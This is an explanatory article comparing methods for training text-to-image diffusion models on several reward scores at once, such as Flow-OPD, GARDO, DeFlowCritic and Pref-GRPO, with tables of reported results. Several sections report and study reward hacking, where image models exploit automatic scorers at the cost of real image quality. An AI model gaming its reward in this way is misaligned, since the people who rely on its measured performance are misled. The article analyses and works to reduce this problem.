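The simplest way to train on several scores is to use their weighted sum. Methods like Flow-GRPO compare images within a group, so only the differences between images matter. A score that varies a lot within the group therefore has more influence than one that varies little, even if both have the same weight.

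Suppose a prompt asks for four giraffes and the model makes four images. The numbers below are invented. The two scores for looks reflect the same preferences, but one uses a scale 50 times as wide. The last three columns give each image's advantage.

| Giraffes in the image | Counting reward | Looks, narrow scale | Looks, wide scale | Counting + narrow | Counting + wide | Each score normalised first |
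|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 22.0 | +1.30 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 23.0 | +0.49 | +1.22 | +0.89 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 22.5 | −0.42 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 21.5 | −1.37 | −1.57 | −1.34 |

On the narrow scale, looks barely change the advantages computed from counting alone. On the wide scale, looks dominate, and the correct picture gets no more credit than the one with two giraffes.

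Something similar seems to have happened in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained Stable Diffusion 3 on a combination of PickScore and OCR accuracy. OCR accuracy reached 0.91, the same as when it was the only reward. PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below its value of 21.70 before this training, although it was part of the reward.

One remedy is to compute a separate advantage for each score within the group and then take the weighted sum. The survey of GRPO methods by Liu and colleagues describes this as part of a method called Multi-GRPO. The last column of the table shows the result, which no longer depends on the scale of each score. The picture with five giraffes still comes first, however, because equal weights give looks as much importance as counting. Normalising the scores doesn't determine how much a nicer picture should count against a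 wrong number of giraffes. It can also exaggerate trivial differences in looks by scaling them up to the size of the differences in counting.

### Alternating between rewards

Another approach is to use one reward at a time, each with its own prompts. In *Flow-OPD*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way as a baseline for their own method. For every three epochs on GenEval prompts, they trained the model for one on OCR prompts and one on PickScore prompts. Each group of images is scored with only one of these rewards, so their scales can't clash. But the GenEval epochs don't penalise ugly images, and an update that improves spelling can undo some of what the model learned about counting.

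Fang and colleagues added the rewards one by one and measured the results.

| Rewards used | GenEval | OCR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| + OCR accuracy | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| + PickScore | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| + DeQA | 0.73 | 0.83 |

They explain the decline as interference between updates. For a small update, the change in score k is roughly

change in score k ≈ (direction that would raise score k) · (actual update),

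where the dot is the dot product of two vectors with one entry per weight in the network. If the update for another reward points the opposite way, the product is negative and score k falls. The explanation is plausible, but they don't report measurements of these directions. Each new reward also takes up some of the training, which could slow progress on GenEval without any interference. The last step may have suffered from a scale problem as well, because DeQA has no prompts of its own and the researchers added it to the other rewards with equal weight.

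Liang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that the training method matters. They trained on CLIPScore, HPSv2.1 and GenEval together, using a network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished image. They compared a version of this network that has a single output for all three rewards with one that has a separate output for each. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, separate outputs raised GenEval from 0.42 to 0.50, HPSv2.1 from 0.314 to 0.344 and CLIPScore from 0.280 to 0.290. The rewards were the same in both versions, so at least part of the apparent conflict between them came from how the model learned from them.

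Liang and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are less clear. A group-based method scored 0.96 on GenEval when that was the only reward, but only 0.77 with all three rewards. Their method reached 0.92 with all three, but scored 0.313 on HPSv2.1, against 0.339 for the group-based method. Its higher GenEval score may therefore partly come from a different balance between the scores. They also found that adding HPSv2.1 to GenEval training brought back richer backgrounds, but that the model could still come to rely on shortcuts if training went on long enough.

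### Distilling several specialists into one model

Flow-OPD trains a separate specialist for each reward and then teaches a single student model to imitate them. The student starts to generate an image, and at each step the specialist for that kind of prompt predicts which direction it would take from the same half-finished image. Training reduces

weight × ‖student's direction − specialist's direction‖².

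The student therefore gets a detailed correction at every step instead of one number per image, and training doesn't require adding a spelling score to a counting score. Another specialist, trained on DeQA and PickScore, supervises the student on every prompt. It works like a KL penalty, but pulls the student toward a model that makes better-looking images instead of toward the original model.

The table compares the student with its main specialists and the mixed baseline. "Merged" means training started from a model made by combining the specialists' weights.

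| Model | GenEval | OCR accuracy | DeQA | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 21.64 |
| GenEval specialist | 0.94 | 0.65 | 4.01 | 21.53 |
| OCR specialist | 0.64 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 21.69 |
| PickScore specialist | 0.51 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 23.19 |
| Mixed baseline | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4.33 | 21.84 |
| Mixed baseline, merged | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.18 | 21.87 |
| Flow-OPD, merged | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.31 | 23.05 |

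The student nearly matches each specialist on that specialist's own score. The fairest comparison is with the merged baseline, which had the same starting point. The student scores 0.09 higher than this baseline on GenEval and 0.07 higher on OCR accuracy. The gain in PickScore is harder to explain. When the student instead started from a model fine-tuned on the specialists' images, it did almost as well on GenEval and OCR accuracy, but its PickScore was only 21.83.

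The extra specialist accounts for most of the improvement in looks. Adding it raised the student's aesthetic score from 5.89 to 6.23 and its ImageReward from 1.26 to 1.36. Without it, the student scored about the same as the mixed baseline, which had 5.93 and 1.23.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the student copies its teachers' mistakes. If the GenEval specialist has learned to draw objects in a style that suits the detector, the student will probably learn that style too and get higher GenEval scores for it. On T2I-CompBench++, the student beat the mixed baseline in all seven categories they report, including counting (0.684 versus 0.639), which suggests that its skills aren't limited to GenEval's prompts. But all the evidence comes from automatic scores.

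### Adding an aesthetic reward to GenEval

In *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (2026), Khan, Yu and colleagues give the clearest recent example of a trade-off. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, with and without the LAION aesthetic score as a second reward, and tested the resulting models on GenEval 2. The "fast" runs omit the KL penalty and classifier-free guidance during training.

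| Reward | GenEval 2 | Aesthetic | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.10 | 5.51 | 6.66 |
| GenEval, standard | 23.40 | 5.41 | 7.13 |
| GenEval, fast | 22.70 | 5.17 | 4.45 |
| GenEval + aesthetic, fast | 12.50 | 6.91 | 6.89 |
| DeFlowCritic, fast | 21.44 | 5.66 | 8.07 |

Adding the aesthetic reward raised the aesthetic score by 1.74 but cut the GenEval 2 score almost in half, to well below the untrained model's. The drop was smaller on T2I-CompBench++, where the overall score fell from 58.64 to 55.24 but stayed above the untrained model's 52.37.

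An aesthetic score of 6.91 is very high, so the aesthetic reward had evidently changed the model a great deal, with no KL penalty to limit the change. A smaller weight on that reward might have produced a better balance, but the study reports only one run of this kind. That run shows that this combination failed, but it is weak evidence that high GenEval scores and attractive images are incompatible.

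Khan and colleagues' alternative, DeFlowCritic, uses a single reward for both prompt fit and appearance. They had GPT-Image-1.5 generate images, discarded those with mistakes or visible flaws, and kept about 5,000 for training. Each image has one correct prompt and several wrong ones, and each prompt's score depends on how much of it is wrong. For a picture of a pink cat and yellow scissors, the correct prompt scores 1, a prompt with one wrong colour scores 0.75, one with two wrong colours scores 0.5, and one that names two other objects scores 0. A modified copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium then learns to predict these scores from a half-finished, noisy image.

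The critic gives higher scores to better-looking images, although nothing in its training data labels one image as uglier than another. The researchers collected 200 images from each of three models and kept only those that a vision-language model judged to match their prompts. The critic gave GPT-Image-1.5's images an average of 0.97, the trained model's 0.96 and the original model's 0.82. The critic may be responding to how closely an image resembles the polished ones in its training set, but the original model's images could also contain small mistakes that the vision-language model missed.

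DeFlowCritic scored about 2 points lower than standard GenEval training on GenEval 2, but higher on both measures of looks. It also worked with other models, raising FLUX.1-dev's GenEval 2 score from 21.40 to 28.49 and its HPSv3 score from 7.89 to 9.02. Training took about a tenth as long as the standard method, but so did fast training on GenEval alone, so the speedup doesn't come from the critic. The researchers report no repeated runs and no human ratings.

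### Penalising only suspicious images

GARDO trains on a single reward and uses ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor only to pick the images that get a KL penalty. He and colleagues measure how suspicious an image's reward is by comparing rankings:

uncertainty = share of the batch it beats on the reward − average share it beats on the other scores.

If an image beats 95% of the batch on OCR accuracy but only 20% on ImageReward and 30% on the aesthetic score, its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Because the formula uses ranks, the scores' different scales don't matter.

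GARDO resets the penalty's reference model to the current one at least every 100 updates, and sooner if the two drift too far apart. It also gives more credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training did not use PickScore or HPSv3. Variety is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

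| Reward and method | Trained score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR, no penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| OCR, penalty on all images | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR, GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| OCR, GARDO, longer training | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
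| GenEval, penalty on all images | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

With OCR accuracy as the reward, GARDO learned almost as fast as training without a penalty, and both unseen scores stayed at the untrained model's level. With GenEval as the reward, it did much better than training without a penalty, but HPSv3 still fell from 9.70 to 9.27. Part of the improvement came from the extra credit for unusual images rather than the selective penalty. Without that credit, HPSv3 was 8.61 and variety was 19.98.

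Some trade-off remained even with GARDO. When He and colleagues extended the OCR run from 600 to 1,400 updates, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but PickScore, HPSv3 and variety fell. The penalty on all images looks worse in this comparison partly because every GenEval run had the same number of updates. Flow-GRPO also reached 0.95 with such a penalty when it was trained for longer.

He and colleagues also tried adding the scores, weighting OCR accuracy at 0.8 and the aesthetic score and ImageReward at 0.1 each. OCR accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO. They show only how the reward changed, so readers can't tell whether the sum protected the images better.

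### Replacing scores with pairwise wins

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking to dividing by the group's standard deviation, which exaggerates tiny gaps between preference scores. Their method instead has a vision-language model compare every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins.

Basing advantages on wins limits the effect of outliers. In a group of 24 images, one image with an unusually low score can have an advantage of −4.8, but win-based advantages stay within about ±1.7 if the judge ranks the images consistently.

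Pairwise wins still exaggerate small differences between images. With four images and a consistent judge, the win shares are always 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so the advantages are the same whether the images differ a lot or barely at all. The benefit must come from limiting outliers, or from a judge that is better at comparing two images than at scoring one.

The table gives results for FLUX.1-dev. UniGenBench is the researchers' own test of how well images match their prompts. It uses 600 prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

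| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS + CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pairwise wins | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training on HPS alone raised the scores for looks and lowered those for prompt fit. Adding CLIP reversed that drop and barely lowered PickScore, so a simple sum of scores can work when the second measures something the first gives little weight. The researchers still saw signs of reward hacking in images from the combined training, though less than with HPS alone.

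Training on pairwise wins raised every score the most, but the pairwise judge is UnifiedReward-Think, which writes out its reasoning before it decides. Part of the gain over UnifiedReward may come from this stronger judge. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the 24 images for each prompt require 276 comparisons. Wang and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained models.

### Reference images and human evaluators

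Mao and colleagues did ask people to judge the images from their method, Adv-GRPO, which keeps retraining the scorer while the image model learns. Their reference images are good images made with Qwen-Image, a stronger model. Whenever the learning model's images start to score higher on PickScore than the reference images, the researchers treat this as a sign of reward hacking and train the scorer to rank the reference images higher again.

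This doesn't work for OCR accuracy, which is a fixed rule, so for that reward they add a second term, the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference image.

Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO reached almost the same scores on the rewards they were trained on, with 22.78 and 22.82 respectively on PickScore and 0.91 each on OCR accuracy. Twelve evaluators compared their images on 100 prompts for each reward, with three people judging each pair. When PickScore was the reward, they preferred Adv-GRPO's images for quality 70.0% of the time, and when OCR accuracy was the reward, they preferred them for aesthetics 85.3% of the time. Much of the loss in image quality under Flow-GRPO was therefore not necessary to reach these scores.

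Part of the trade-off remained in the human ratings. The version trained on PickScore beat the untrained model in 72.6% of comparisons for aesthetics but tended to lose on quality, a criterion that covered visible defects. The version trained on OCR accuracy beat the untrained model in 77.6% of comparisons for match with the prompt but did slightly worse on aesthetics.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the existing scores with a reward based on how much the model's images resembled reference images. The reward came from a small classifier trained to tell reference images from generated ones. They attached it to DINOv2, an image network that hasn't learned from human preferences. People preferred the trained model to the original on aesthetics, quality and match with the prompt, with a 72.4% win rate on aesthetics. PickScore rose from 21.70 to 21.90, OCR accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval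 from 0.61 to 0.69.

This is the best evidence from human judgments in these studies that looks and prompt fit can improve together. But the researchers used different prompts for the three automatic scores, possibly in separate training runs, so the gains may not all come from one model. The reference images also came from a better model, so part of the improvement is imitation. Ordinary fine-tuning, which also learns by imitation, did worse, losing more than 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality.

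### The cost of combining scores

A model trained on several scores can beat the untrained model on all of them and still score lower than specialists trained on one score each. Flow-OPD's combined model trails the specialists by 0.01 on GenEval and 0.14 on PickScore, but is slightly ahead on OCR accuracy.

Liang and colleagues' combined model kept 93% of the specialist's gain on GenEval, 73% on HPSv2.1 and 66% on CLIPScore. They stopped every run after 300 updates, so the combined model had to learn three tasks in the same number of updates each specialist had for one. Longer training might have narrowed its gap with the specialists.

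Small gaps like Flow-OPD's suggest that most of the conflict between these scores comes from training. But these are gaps between automatic scores, which can miss the same defects. Fang and colleagues show an image from the DiffusionNFT model with the right text and sunset but also malformed hands, stray oranges and plastic-looking surfaces. This is one example, chosen by researchers with a competing method, but the model improved on all eight scores in its table.

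The human ratings don't yet cover models with GenEval scores above 0.9. Mao and colleagues' DINOv2 model, which people preferred on all three aspects, reached only 0.69. Flow-OPD, GARDO and DeFlowCritic all exceeded 0.9, but none of these studies had people compare the images.
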